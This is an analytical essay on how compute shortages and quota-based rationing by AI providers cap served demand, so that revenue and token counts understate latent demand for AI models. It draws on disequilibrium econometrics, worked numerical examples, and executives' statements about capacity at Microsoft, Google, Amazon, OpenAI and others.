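# Compute Shortages and Rate Limits as a Ceiling on Observed AI Demand

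## Why capacity matters when AI use is taken as a sign of AI ability

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. Their sales depend on customer demand and on how much computing power (compute) they have for answering requests. At several points since 2023, they have had too little. These shortages matter beyond the customers who had to wait, because analysts use revenue, usage counts and user numbers to check claims about how fast AI is improving. When a company cannot serve everyone who wants its models, those figures are limited by what it can supply.

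### From test scores to sales figures

The usual measure of a model's ability is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that the leading models score near the top. Two models that both score close to 100 percent may still differ greatly in ability, but the benchmark no longer measures the difference.

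A capability index gets around this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score with no fixed maximum, so analysts can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from 41 benchmarks.

The price of the longer scale is that its numbers have no natural unit. Ho and colleagues assume that the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* follows an S-shaped curve:

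score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Only the difference between C_m and D_b counts, so adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Stretching the scale doesn't change the predictions either, provided the slopes shrink to match. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it calls absolute values on the index meaningless by themselves. An analyst can say that models gained twice as many points this year as last, but it is much harder to say what ten points are worth to anyone.

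The index also inherits a weakness from its underlying tests, since developers can tune their models to do well on them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four capability metrics, and this weakness made it natural to ask whether anyone outside the tests had noticed. Paying customers seem to offer good evidence because they spend their own money on their own tasks, and a developer cannot train a model on the answers.

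*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) takes revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that AI has become substantially more useful within months. The companies' combined run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion by August. The paper carefully considers one rival explanation, diffusion, which is the spread of existing technology to new customers. It treats compute as something that revenue pays for and that then yields better AI, but does not consider that compute might limit revenue.

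A more formal version appears in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which estimates how demand for a version of a model depends on its capability. Multiplying the sensitivity of demand to capability by the pace of frontier improvement gives about 2.3 log points a year. The result is about the same when the paper replaces its own capability measure with the Epoch index, in a check using 93 model versions. Taken at face value, this estimate means that an unchanged version loses around nine-tenths of its demand in a year as better ones appear.

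Both analyses rely on the same reasoning. A more capable model can do more tasks that are worth paying for, so customers want more of it at the going price, and the added demand appears in the sales figures. Diffusion and price changes complicate the early steps. A capacity shortage breaks the last step, because demand can rise without any of the increase appearing in the sales figures.

### What a request costs the provider

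In the AI industry, "inference" means running a trained model to answer requests. Providers count this work, and usually price it, in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Serving compute is the computing power used to answer customers' requests. Research compute is the computing power a developer uses for experiments and training, which could otherwise serve customers.

Generating each token takes substantial computation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how much for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), of which about 32 billion are active for each token. Each active parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, so a single token takes about 64 billion operations, not counting the computation needed to relate it to earlier text. The chips must also read about 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory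 for each step of output.

Many users can share that last cost if the provider handles their requests together, so up to a point each extra user adds little to it. Epoch AI's simplified calculation puts that point at roughly 870 simultaneous users for a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, assuming 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. Beyond it, the rack's total output stops rising and each new user slows down the others. With 25,000 input tokens, a typical length for coding agents, the limit falls to about 130 users.

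Heavy use raises a provider's costs much more with AI than with earlier internet services. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher and co-founder of Epoch AI, explained the difference in a spring 2026 interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A heavy user of Google's office software costs Google little more than a light one, so a flat monthly fee for effectively unlimited use makes sense. With AI, ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. If ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute.

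AI companies sell much of their consumer service at a flat rate, commonly $20 a month, and a subscriber can easily use more compute than the fee covers. Per-token billing avoids this problem because customers pay for what they use. Such usage-based fees from enterprise customers made up roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

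A usage cap on a flat-rate plan is weak evidence of a compute shortage unless other evidence supports it. A company may impose a cap because its chips are fully used, or because heavy subscribers lose it money even while chips sit idle. Elon Musk cited cost as the reason for slowing down an AI agent service, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became 'unsustainably high'*.

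Developers also don't use all their chips to serve customers. Heim cited reports that about 60 percent of compute went to research and development. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a similar split in the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, with half for research, a tenth for developing the final models and 40 percent for inference. Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 was weighted even more toward research, with $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure and $2.4 billion for serving customers, according to Kahn's account of its prospectus.

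A company that turns customers away is thus usually running experiments on chips that could have served them. Whether this is a choice or a true shortage makes little difference to someone reading the sales figures, since the customers go unserved either way. But the ceiling can move when managers shift chips between experiments and customers, even if the company buys no new ones.

### Why new capacity takes so long

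Adding chips takes much longer than moving them. Patel said that a cloud company usually signs a customer first, borrows against that commitment, and builds with the money. The buildings have to go up about a year before the chips arrive, and orders for power-plant turbines go in about a year before that.

Each supplier in the chain has its own reason for being slow to expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, cannot afford a half-empty factory, so, as Heim put it, it tells a customer who asks for 100 times more chips that he is crazy. Gas turbine makers had seen a flat market for a decade before AI companies approached them. Memory makers lack clean-room space. The main bottleneck has also changed over time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes earlier limits in chip packaging and data-centre power, followed by a shortage of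 factory capacity for advanced processors and memory, which held back cloud companies ready to spend more.

Buyers respond by booking ahead, which leaves less for anyone whose needs grow unexpectedly. By April 2026, the three big memory producers had sold most of their supply for the year, and customers had already reserved a good part of the supply of an Amazon AI chip due in 2027, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* cites a remark in the Wall Street Journal by the head of one cloud infrastructure firm, who said that all the electricity available through 2026 was already committed.

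Companies that can pay more can get capacity faster. SpaceX built data centres without first lining up a customer and, according to Patel, then sold that capacity to Anthropic at well above the usual rate. A single company's capacity can therefore jump within months, while the world's total grows only as fast as factories can produce the hardware.

Long lead times force providers to guess future demand when they order compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. His company's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion annualised. If he had extended that trend, he would have ordered a trillion dollars a year of compute starting at the end of 2027, and even $800 billion in revenue would then have bankrupted the company. He instead bought enough for strong growth but not for the full tenfold,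 and accepted the risk of demand that Anthropic could not serve.

The contracts add to the case for caution. Anthropic owes much of its compute bill however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out. Buying too little compute also costs money, because customers who run into limits and outages go to competitors. Axios' *AI's compute wars* weighs that danger against the damage to margins from buying too much. Still, a company can survive losing customers for a while more easily than it can survive a trillion-dollar order it cannot pay for.

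A provider that reasons like Amodei will run short of compute when demand exceeds its forecast. A surprisingly good model is one of the most likely causes of that excess demand. Compute shortages may therefore limit sales most in the months when AI ability is rising fastest.

### Why providers ration by quota

In a textbook market, a seller who runs short raises the price until demand matches supply. Heim expects AI companies to do this eventually, but in spring 2026 he judged that they preferred rate limits, which cap how much a customer may use in a given period, because everyone can still use the product. OpenAI showed a similar preference that September. When demand for its new model, Astra, exceeded capacity, the company stopped selling its $200 monthly plan to new customers instead of raising the price. Its head of product called this the smallest step that would keep access as broad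 as possible, according to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

The way companies sell AI gives them further reasons to cap use rather than raise prices. Flat-rate plans have no per-token price to raise, and a higher monthly fee would drive away light users along with heavy ones. Demand also peaks when people are awake, so a cap that applies only at busy hours frees chips when they are scarce, which a monthly fee cannot do. Rivals can also respond to caps. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios.

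Large business customers usually pay by the token, so raising prices should reduce their demand. Yet *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google limited even Meta's use of its Gemini models when demand exceeded capacity. Tech Brew, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes price rises as the first or only option when new infrastructure runs short. Limits like the one on Meta suggest that AI companies use quotas at least as readily.

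The choice between raising prices and setting quotas affects how much demand a company's accounts show. If the company raises its price, strong demand appears as more revenue for the same number of tokens, but requests refused under a quota never appear in the accounts.

### Served demand and latent demand

Suppose a bakery can bake 100 loaves a day and sells out every morning. It sells 100 loaves whether 110 people want one or 300. Then the baker finds a much better recipe, and the queue doubles, but sales stay at 100. A month later a second oven arrives and sales jump to 200, although the bread is the same as the week before. Anyone judging the bread by sales would miss the improvement when it happened, and would later attribute the extra sales from the second oven to better bread.

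The loaves sold are served demand, the use that took place and appears in the data. Latent demand is what customers would have bought at the current price if there were no limit on baking. The two are equal on a slow day with bread left on the shelf. They differ when the oven becomes a binding constraint, a limit low enough that the baker refuses, delays or skimps on some of what people want. Some of the people turned away will buy from the bakery across the street, so the town's total sales are a better guide to latent demand than one shop's, unless every shop has sold out. AI customers also switch providers. Tech Brew reports that frequent outages pushed some of Anthropic's enterprise clients to competitors.

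Whether AI providers as a group have sold out is disputed and depends on the date. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while rough proxies for demand were growing about tenfold. But the tenfold figure comes from counts of tokens that providers processed, so it measures only the demand they served, and it mixes small models with large ones. It cannot by itself show how much use customers went without. Judging how far sales can still serve as a check on AI ability requires evidence of when capacity limited use, for which companies, and by how much.

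## What sales can reveal when supply runs short

A sold-out bakery's sales don't show how much more its customers would have bought. Economists encountered this problem in markets such as housing and natural gas long before AI companies did. They start with the short-side rule, under which the quantity sold at a fixed price is the smaller of what customers want and what sellers can provide.

Q = min(D, S)

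Here Q is served demand (sales), D is latent demand and S is capacity. Sales equal latent demand until it reaches capacity. Beyond that point, sales equal capacity, and further increases in demand do not raise them.

Maddala (1979), in *Methods of Estimation for Models of Markets with Bounded Price Variation*, notes that almost all econometric work on such markets assumes the rule, although it is valid only where some mechanism allocates the available supply among buyers. On a futures exchange that limits price movements, trading stops once the price hits the limit, so Q is zero. The rule suits AI companies well because they keep serving customers during a shortage and use quotas or queues to allocate access.

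Maddala's first example is a market with a price ceiling, such as natural gas. Below the ceiling, the price moves until demand equals supply. Once the price reaches the ceiling, sales equal supply, and demand is larger by an unknown amount. No law caps the price of AI tokens, but when a company keeps its prices fixed and rations use with quotas, its accounts also leave out an unknown amount of demand.

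### When the limit is known

The easiest case is a visible limit. In 1958 the economist James Tobin studied household spending on durable goods. Spending cannot fall below zero, and many households in his data had spent nothing. Amemiya's *Tobit Models* credits him with the first economic model built for data with such a limit.

Tobin assumed that behind each household's recorded spending lay an unobserved figure, which could be negative. It depended on the household's circumstances plus a random error that followed a bell curve. Recorded spending equalled this figure when it was positive and was zero when it was negative. An ordinary straight line fitted to such data is too flat, because zeros take the place of negative values at the low end.

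A limit at the top works the same way in reverse. Suppose the bakery's oven makes exactly 100 loaves a day, x is the quality of the bread, y* is the number of loaves customers want and y is the number sold:

y* = a + b·x + u

y = min(y*, 100)

These data are censored, so any demand above 100 appears as 100. To estimate b, the effect of quality on demand, the analyst calculates how likely each day's result was. For a day with sales of 80, this is the probability that demand was exactly 80, and for a sold-out day, it is the probability that demand was 100 or more. Her estimates are the values of a and b that make the whole record most likely.

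She can do this only if she knows the limit, can tell which days reached it, and has enough days below it. Even then, her estimate of demand on sold-out days depends on the assumed bell curve, because the sales record doesn't show how long the queue was. Outsiders who study AI companies have less information than she does, because they rarely know a provider's serving capacity, which keeps changing, and monthly sales totals don't show the hours when it ran out.

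### When nobody recorded the limit

Jaffee and Fair (1972), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, took on this harder case. Imagine that the oven makes a different number of loaves each day and the ledger shows only that the bakery sold 93. Perhaps 93 people wanted bread, or perhaps the oven produced 93 loaves and the queue went home hungry. In symbols, for day or month t:

D_t = a·x_t + u_t

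S_t = b·z_t + v_t

Q_t = min(D_t, S_t)

The x's are influences on demand, the z's are influences on supply, and u and v are random errors. The analyst sees x, z and the quantity traded, Q, but never D and S separately. If the market clears, she can set both equal to Q. Jaffee and Fair point out that without that condition, she cannot in general set either equal to Q.

They proposed four methods and tried them on the housing and mortgage market. One method requires no assumption about how sellers set prices. For a month with sales of 93, it adds the probability that demand was 93 and supply was larger to the probability that supply was 93 and demand was larger. It then estimates the demand and supply equations and divides the months into shortage and surplus at the same time. The results depend heavily on choosing the right x's and z's.

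The other three methods use price changes to tell shortages from surpluses. They treat a month of rising prices as a shortage, when sales equal the quantity supplied, and a month of falling prices as a surplus, when sales equal the quantity demanded. One also treats the size of the price change as a measure of the size of the shortage.

Sorting months by price biases the estimates. The random shocks that push a month into shortage also affect its sales, so the errors within each group no longer average out to zero. Kelejian and Fair (1974), in a follow-up also titled *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, modified one of the sorting methods so that its estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium* (Nelson and Maddala, 1974) includes a version where the price change has a random part of its own, so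 it is an imperfect indicator of shortage.

For AI, the indicator may be misleading. A provider that rations by quota can have a severe shortage without changing its prices, and technical progress keeps lowering prices. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. A rule that treats falling prices as a sign of ample supply would therefore classify sales in nearly every month as limited by demand, including months when providers turned customers away. Comparing the price of a token with the cost of producing it is more useful, but outsiders can only estimate that cost.

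An analyst can also learn more about supply than about demand from shortage months. In his price-ceiling model, Maddala shows that with enough of these months, she can estimate the supply equation without the extra variables economists normally need. To estimate demand, she still needs something that shifts supply but not demand, such as a late power connection at a data centre. The release of a better model would not qualify, because it raises demand.

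### What a trend line through sales measures

Most people who read AI revenue figures fit no system of equations. They draw a line through sales and read off its slope. Under the short-side rule, that slope is a weighted average:

growth of sales = π × growth of demand + (1 − π) × growth of supply

Here π is the probability that demand is below supply, and the growth rates are in logarithms. If shortages never occur, π is 1 and the line measures demand. If supply always limits sales, π is 0 and the line measures only supply, so demand could grow twice as fast without changing the slope.

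The same arithmetic applies when an analyst relates sales to scores on a capability index. Suppose each extra point raises demand by 4 percent, capacity is unrelated to the score, and capacity limits sales in three months out of four. Sales then rise by about 1 percent per point, a quarter of the true effect. But capacity and index scores have both risen over time, so an analyst who leaves capacity out will also credit better models with growth that came from new chips. The first error lowers the estimate and the second raises it, so the estimate can look reasonable only because the two happen to offset each other.

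Capped sales still contain some information about demand, because providers order compute based on demand forecasts. Today's capacity reflects what managers and lenders expected when they signed the contracts, but not a surge they failed to predict.

### An example with numbers

Suppose demand grows tenfold a year, capacity grows 3.4-fold, and demand starts at half of capacity. With capacity at 100 units at the start and t measured in years:

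D(t) = 50 × 10^t

S(t) = 100 × 3.4^t

The growth rates echo the estimates that Epoch AI published in May 2026. The starting ratio is invented.

Capacity starts to limit sales when demand catches up with it, which happens when (10/3.4)^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln 2.94, or about 0.64 years. Sales therefore equal demand for the first 7.7 months and capacity after that.

| Months from start | Latent demand | Capacity | Served demand | Share of demand served |
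|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| 6 | 158 | 184 | 158 | 100% |
| 7.7 | 220 | 220 | 220 | 100% |
| 12 | 500 | 340 | 340 | 68% |
| 18 | 1,581 | 627 | 627 | 40% |
| 24 | 5,000 | 1,156 | 1,156 | 23% |

After two years, latent demand has grown 100-fold and served use about 23-fold, and the provider meets about 23 percent of demand. (The two 23s match only because demand happens to have grown exactly 100-fold.)

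Demand grew tenfold in each year, but the served column shows use growing 6.8-fold in the first year and 3.4-fold in the second. Someone who saw only that column might conclude that interest in AI was cooling. A trend line through the logarithms of the monthly served figures for the whole period gives growth of about 4.5-fold a year, but neither demand nor capacity ever grew at that rate.

The date when the limit binds depends heavily on the invented starting ratio of demand to capacity. The limit binds after almost 26 months if demand begins at a tenth of capacity, but after about five weeks if it begins at nine-tenths. From then on, served use grows 3.4-fold a year and the share of demand served falls by about two-thirds each year, regardless of the starting ratio.

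If every provider had been at a fixed limit throughout, the token counts behind the published tenfold rate could have grown only as fast as capacity. Either some providers had spare capacity, or providers found ways to get more tokens from the chips they had.

### Letting the price rise

The analysis so far has held the price fixed, but some models of AI markets let it adjust. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026), a study of blockchains whose computations have a practical use, includes an inference market in which the price adjusts until supply equals demand. Everyone willing to pay that price can buy, so a shortage appears only as a higher price.

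How well revenue tracks demand in such a market depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity has a constant value ε, the price must rise by a factor of (D/S)^(1/ε) to bring demand down to capacity. At the end of the two-year example, D/S is about 4.3:

- With an elasticity of 1, the price rises 4.3-fold and revenue grows 100-fold, exactly in line with latent demand at the old price.
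- With an elasticity of 2, customers give up more easily. The price roughly doubles and revenue grows 48-fold.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, the price rises almost 19-fold and revenue more than 400-fold.

Revenue in a market that clears is therefore far more informative than revenue under quotas, but it can still overstate or understate the growth of demand. Pass assumes an elasticity above 1. If that is right for AI, revenue would understate the growth of demand even without quotas.

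In practice, providers raise some prices and also ration capacity. They can also raise their average price without changing the price list, by selling more of their capacity to customers who pay more. For example, a provider might sell 60 units to one group of customers at $2 each and 40 units to another group at $10 each, for an average price of $5.20. If it cuts the first group to 20 units and sells the second group 80, it still sells 100 units, but the average price rises to $8.40 and revenue grows by 62 percent.

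Scarcity gives companies a strong reason to do this. St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* that a large cloud company can use its chips to develop models, serve requests or rent out by the hour. When chips are short, the company has to choose among these uses and will probably favor the one with the best return on capital. Epoch AI predicted a similar split among customers, with the best models going to those willing to pay higher prices and smaller, cheaper models going to everyday users.

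### Why a cap on chips does not cap revenue

A simple identity keeps track of these adjustments. For a company that sells tokens:

revenue = serving chips × share of time in use × tokens per chip × price per token

"Tokens per chip" means the number a chip would produce if it worked for the whole period. The identity is true by definition, so it cannot be wrong, but it separates quantities that a shortage affects in different ways. When four quantities multiply together, their growth rates in logarithms add:

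g(revenue) = g(chips) + g(use) + g(tokens per chip) + g(price)

A hardware shortage limits only the first term, and developers can still raise that term somewhat by moving chips from research to serving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how the largest developers divide their compute between research, training and inference. A developer that increased inference from 40 to 60 percent of its compute would have 50 percent more chips for serving.

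Chips can be in use for a larger share of the time if customers move their work to quiet hours, which Anthropic encouraged with incentives for off-peak use. A provider whose chips are already in use 80 percent of the time can increase their time in use by at most a quarter, since the share cannot exceed 100 percent.

Tokens per chip can increase more. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. St. Amant and colleagues at Microsoft examined an hour of peak traffic and found that long requests slowed short ones on the same chips. Sending requests of different lengths to separate groups of chips roughly halved the number of chips needed for the same work.

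Newer hardware helps as well. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the capacity to serve AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. By that estimate, each unit of computing power could serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If capacity in the worked example grew 4.6-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold, demand would reach the limit after 10.7 months instead of 7.7, and the provider would still meet 42 percent of demand after two years.

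This term can also shrink when requests get longer. Epoch AI calculated in May that the same chips produce 40 times as many output tokens from requests with 8,000 input tokens as from requests with 128,000. If customers switch to long coding sessions, a provider can run out of capacity while its count of output tokens falls.

Suppose a provider receives no new chips for a year. It raises the share of time its chips are in use from 50 to 60 percent, doubles its tokens per chip, and earns a 25 percent higher average price by favouring its best customers. Its revenue triples (1.2 × 2 × 1.25 = 3). St. Amant and colleagues describe hardware scarcity as a hard cap on both revenue growth and the number of requests that companies can serve. That is right only if time in use, tokens per chip and average price stay constant, and their own experiment shows how much one of these can change.

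A shortage even makes efficiency more profitable. When capacity is plentiful, competition tends to lower prices as tokens become cheaper to produce. When customers are already waiting, a provider that doubles the output of its chips can sell the extra tokens at the old price. Revenue growing faster than the supply of chips therefore does not prove that capacity was ample.

Flat-rate subscriptions also weaken the link between revenue and usage. For a subscriber who pays $20 a month, the price per token is $20 divided by the tokens he uses that month. If the provider halves his quota and he uses half as much, the price per token doubles and the month's revenue is unchanged. The shortage affects revenue only later, if he cancels or the provider closes the plan to new customers.

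### Limits that bind only in part

A provider seldom runs out of capacity everywhere at once. For example, a provider that can serve 100 units an hour might have customers who want 150 units an hour during eight busy hours and 60 during the other sixteen. Daily demand is 2,160 units and daily capacity is 2,400, so the provider appears to have capacity to spare. But it serves only 1,760 units, because it turns away 400 during the busy hours. Nearly a fifth of demand goes unmet, even though the provider's chips are in use only 73 percent of the time.

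If demand then rises by 10 percent at every hour, served use rises by only 5.5 percent, because all the growth comes from the quiet hours. Sales therefore still reflect demand when capacity runs short only at some hours, but less closely. A shortage can also exist when average utilisation is well below 100 percent.

The limit may instead apply to one model. Customers who cannot reach the newest model can often use an older one from the same company. If the older model is smaller, each chip produces more tokens, so the company's total token count may rise during a shortage of the model that people most want. That shortage would be visible only in separate figures for each model.

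Totals for the whole industry conceal shortages in the same way. Suppose one company has demand of 150 and capacity of 100, while a rival has demand of 50 and capacity of 100. Together they have exactly enough capacity, yet they serve only 150 units out of 200 unless customers move. In general, adding up the smaller of demand and supply for each company, model and hour gives a figure no larger than the smaller of the two totals:

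Σ min(D_i, S_i) ≤ min(Σ D_i, Σ S_i)

When an AI model is in short supply, some customers switch to another. *Methods of Estimation for Multi-Market Disequilibrium Models* (Ito, 1980) presents a two-market model to capture such spillovers. But customers who have built software around one AI model, or who need its particular strengths, may prefer to wait.

Chips move between companies less easily than customers do. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Much of this other compute is already in use, and a good deal of it is committed under long contracts. A developer may also have to rewrite its software to run on another maker's chips. A leading provider can therefore be short of capacity for months while plenty of chips exist elsewhere, some of them idle.

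### Signs of a binding limit

If capacity is limiting the use of AI, the theory predicts a set of observations that would be surprising in a market with room to spare:

- Served use grows at roughly the pace of serving capacity, and it rises soon after new chips start work, even with no new model and no price cut. With ample capacity, the same delivery would leave more chips idle and sales unchanged.
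- Customers quickly use up a larger allowance when a provider loosens its quotas.
- A much better model brings refusals, waiting lists and tighter quotas, with only a small rise in total use. Use of older models falls as the provider reassigns their chips.
- Refusals and slow responses cluster in the busiest hours, and the provider offers better terms at other times.
- The price of a given model stops falling, or rises, while the cost of serving it continues to fall. Rental prices for chips rise too, including those for older chips that would normally lose value.
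- Revenue grows faster than the number of tokens sold as providers turn to the customers who pay most. Free users and flat-rate subscribers lose their allowances first.
- Rivals with spare capacity gain customers just after a competitor tightens its limits, and they stop gaining once they are full themselves.
- Managers move chips from research to serving customers, and they pay more than the usual rate for capacity they can have soon. A company that imposes quotas only to save money has no reason to do either.

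## What companies say about their own capacity

Only a provider knows how many requests it refuses and how many of its chips stand idle. Providers rarely publish either number, but their executives discuss capacity on quarterly earnings calls with investment analysts. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent) matter most here because their cloud businesses, Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, rent computing power to AI developers and also sell access to AI models. A shortage at one of them can hold back its own AI sales and those of the developers who rent from it.

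An executive's statement about capacity deserves more weight when it includes a number and a date, because it can then turn out to be wrong in public. No later figure can refute a general claim that demand exceeds supply.

### Shortages without a figure

The vaguest claim is also the most common. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a review by a firm that sells access to company filings, covered 42 companies, from memory makers to data-centre landlords. Thirty of them named a shortage of supply or capacity in their two latest quarters. Executives had been saying similar things for at least a year:

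| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Safra Catz, Oracle | Oracle was still "waving off customers" or scheduling them for later |
| November 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI had to cap use and hold back features and models for lack of compute |
| November 2025 | Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Alibaba could not install servers as fast as customer demand grew |
| February 2026 | Logan Kilpatrick, Google | The gap between supply and demand was growing by a "single digit %" every day |
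| July 2026 | Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | "We continue to be supply constrained" |
| July 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | There was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" |
| July 2026 | Andy Jassy, Amazon | Amazon would not have enough capacity for all its demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 |
| October 2026 | Amy Hood, Microsoft | Customer demand still exceeded available supply |

None of these speakers said how much demand went unserved. Kilpatrick, who leads the Google AI Studio product, gave a rate at which the gap was widening but called it a guess, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*. Taken literally, a rate of 1 percent a day would widen the gap 38-fold in a year, and 5 percent a day would widen it more than 50-million-fold. He gave no unit or starting size for the gap, so nobody can test the rate.

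The speakers also mean different things by demand. Meta has built computing power mainly for its own products and researchers, so Zuckerberg was largely describing what his own staff would like to use. Jassy's evidence also covers general-purpose processors, which run ordinary business software as well as AI agents. He reported on Amazon's website that two large customers had asked to buy all of the company's 2026 capacity on one such processor, Graviton.

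Companies can run short of capacity even when they have enough chips. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* quotes Amazon's management as saying in autumn 2025 that nothing constrained its purchases from Nvidia. At about the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in because he lacked buildings with power. By July 2026 Google was renting capacity from other companies as a stopgap while starting to sell its own AI chips for use in customers' data centres, which suggests that its shortage was not only of chips but also of places to run them. Counts of chips sold can therefore overstate how many requests the industry could serve.

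A company can also grow very fast while it is short of capacity. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

Altman has said more than most about lost business. In August 2025 he told reporters that OpenAI had better models than the ones it sold but lacked the capacity to offer them. Outsiders could not check that claim, but they could check one he made in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its $200 plan. He said that the company had run out of chips, would add tens of thousands the following week, and would then open the model to $20 subscribers. OpenAI gave them access the following week.

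### What Azure's growth would have been

Microsoft has come closest to putting a number on sales it gave up. On its earnings call of 28 January 2026, a Morgan Stanley analyst said investors were worried that capital spending was growing faster than expected and Azure perhaps a little slower. Azure's revenue had risen 39 percent in a year. Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that growth "would have been over 40" if all the AI chips installed in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure (Microsoft, 2026).

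The stated difference is small. If Azure's revenue in the same quarter a year earlier is set at 100, actual revenue was 139 and revenue in Hood's alternative was more than 140, or at least 0.7 percent higher. Directions on Microsoft (2025) puts Azure's revenue for the year to June 2025 at just over $75 billion, or about $19 billion a quarter, so one percentage point of growth is worth roughly $190 million. Hood did not specify how far "over 40" growth would have been, so it could have been 45 percent.

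Her figure is at best a lower bound on latent demand. It covers only chips that arrived during those six months, some of which presumably came too late to earn much, and leaves out the chips that Microsoft was already using for other purposes. It also describes what Azure could have sold with more supply, and if demand was higher still, supply would have limited those sales too.

Hood said Microsoft first meets the needs of its own AI products, such as the Copilot assistants in its office software and on its programming site GitHub, and then sets chips aside for research and product development. Azure gets the remainder. She told analysts to read her Azure forecast as "an allocated capacity guide", and Nadella added that Microsoft did not want to maximise just one of its businesses.

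So Hood's forecast that day of 37 to 38 percent growth for the next quarter reflected Microsoft's internal priorities as much as its customers' demand. An analyst who compares Azure's growth with a capability index is partly measuring how managers allocated new chips. The chips that went to Copilot also served AI users, but mostly for a flat fee per user, so heavier use added little to revenue at first.

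Outsiders can see what happens when Azure unexpectedly gets more capacity, although they cannot rerun the quarter with a different split. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft's engineers got more work out of existing chips and brought new ones into service sooner than planned. Azure grew 43 percent, ahead of expectations, and Hood said customers had quickly bought the additional capacity, according to the July transcript from Microsoft (2026). She forecast growth of about 45 percent for the following quarter, and Azure grew 48 percent.

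A binding limit should produce this pattern, but Microsoft changed other things at the same time. GitHub Copilot began charging by use in June, which brought in more revenue than expected. Prices mattered as well. 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese report on the October call, relays Hood's remark that the price of tokens from high-quality models was higher than expected.

The October results also suggest that growth depends on more than deliveries of new capacity. Some capacity that Microsoft had planned to rent from other companies slipped to the second half of its financial year. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reports that capital spending came to $45.2 billion against a forecast of more than $50 billion. Azure still beat its revenue forecast because efficiency and prices made up for the late capacity.

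Over a longer period, capacity and revenue grow at similar rates. Nadella said in July that Microsoft was on track to roughly double its overall capacity in two years, or about 41 percent a year. Azure's revenue also grew 41 percent in the year to June 2026. Some of the match must be coincidence, since Microsoft measures capacity in gigawatts, newer chips do more work per watt, and Azure receives only part of the total. But if supply limits the market, capacity and revenue should grow at similar rates.

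In July 2025 Microsoft's Hood expected supply constraints to ease during the financial year that had just begun. She had withdrawn that forecast by October, as Directions on Microsoft noted, and a year later she was still reporting a shortage. An executive using the shortage as an excuse would have had little reason to predict its end.

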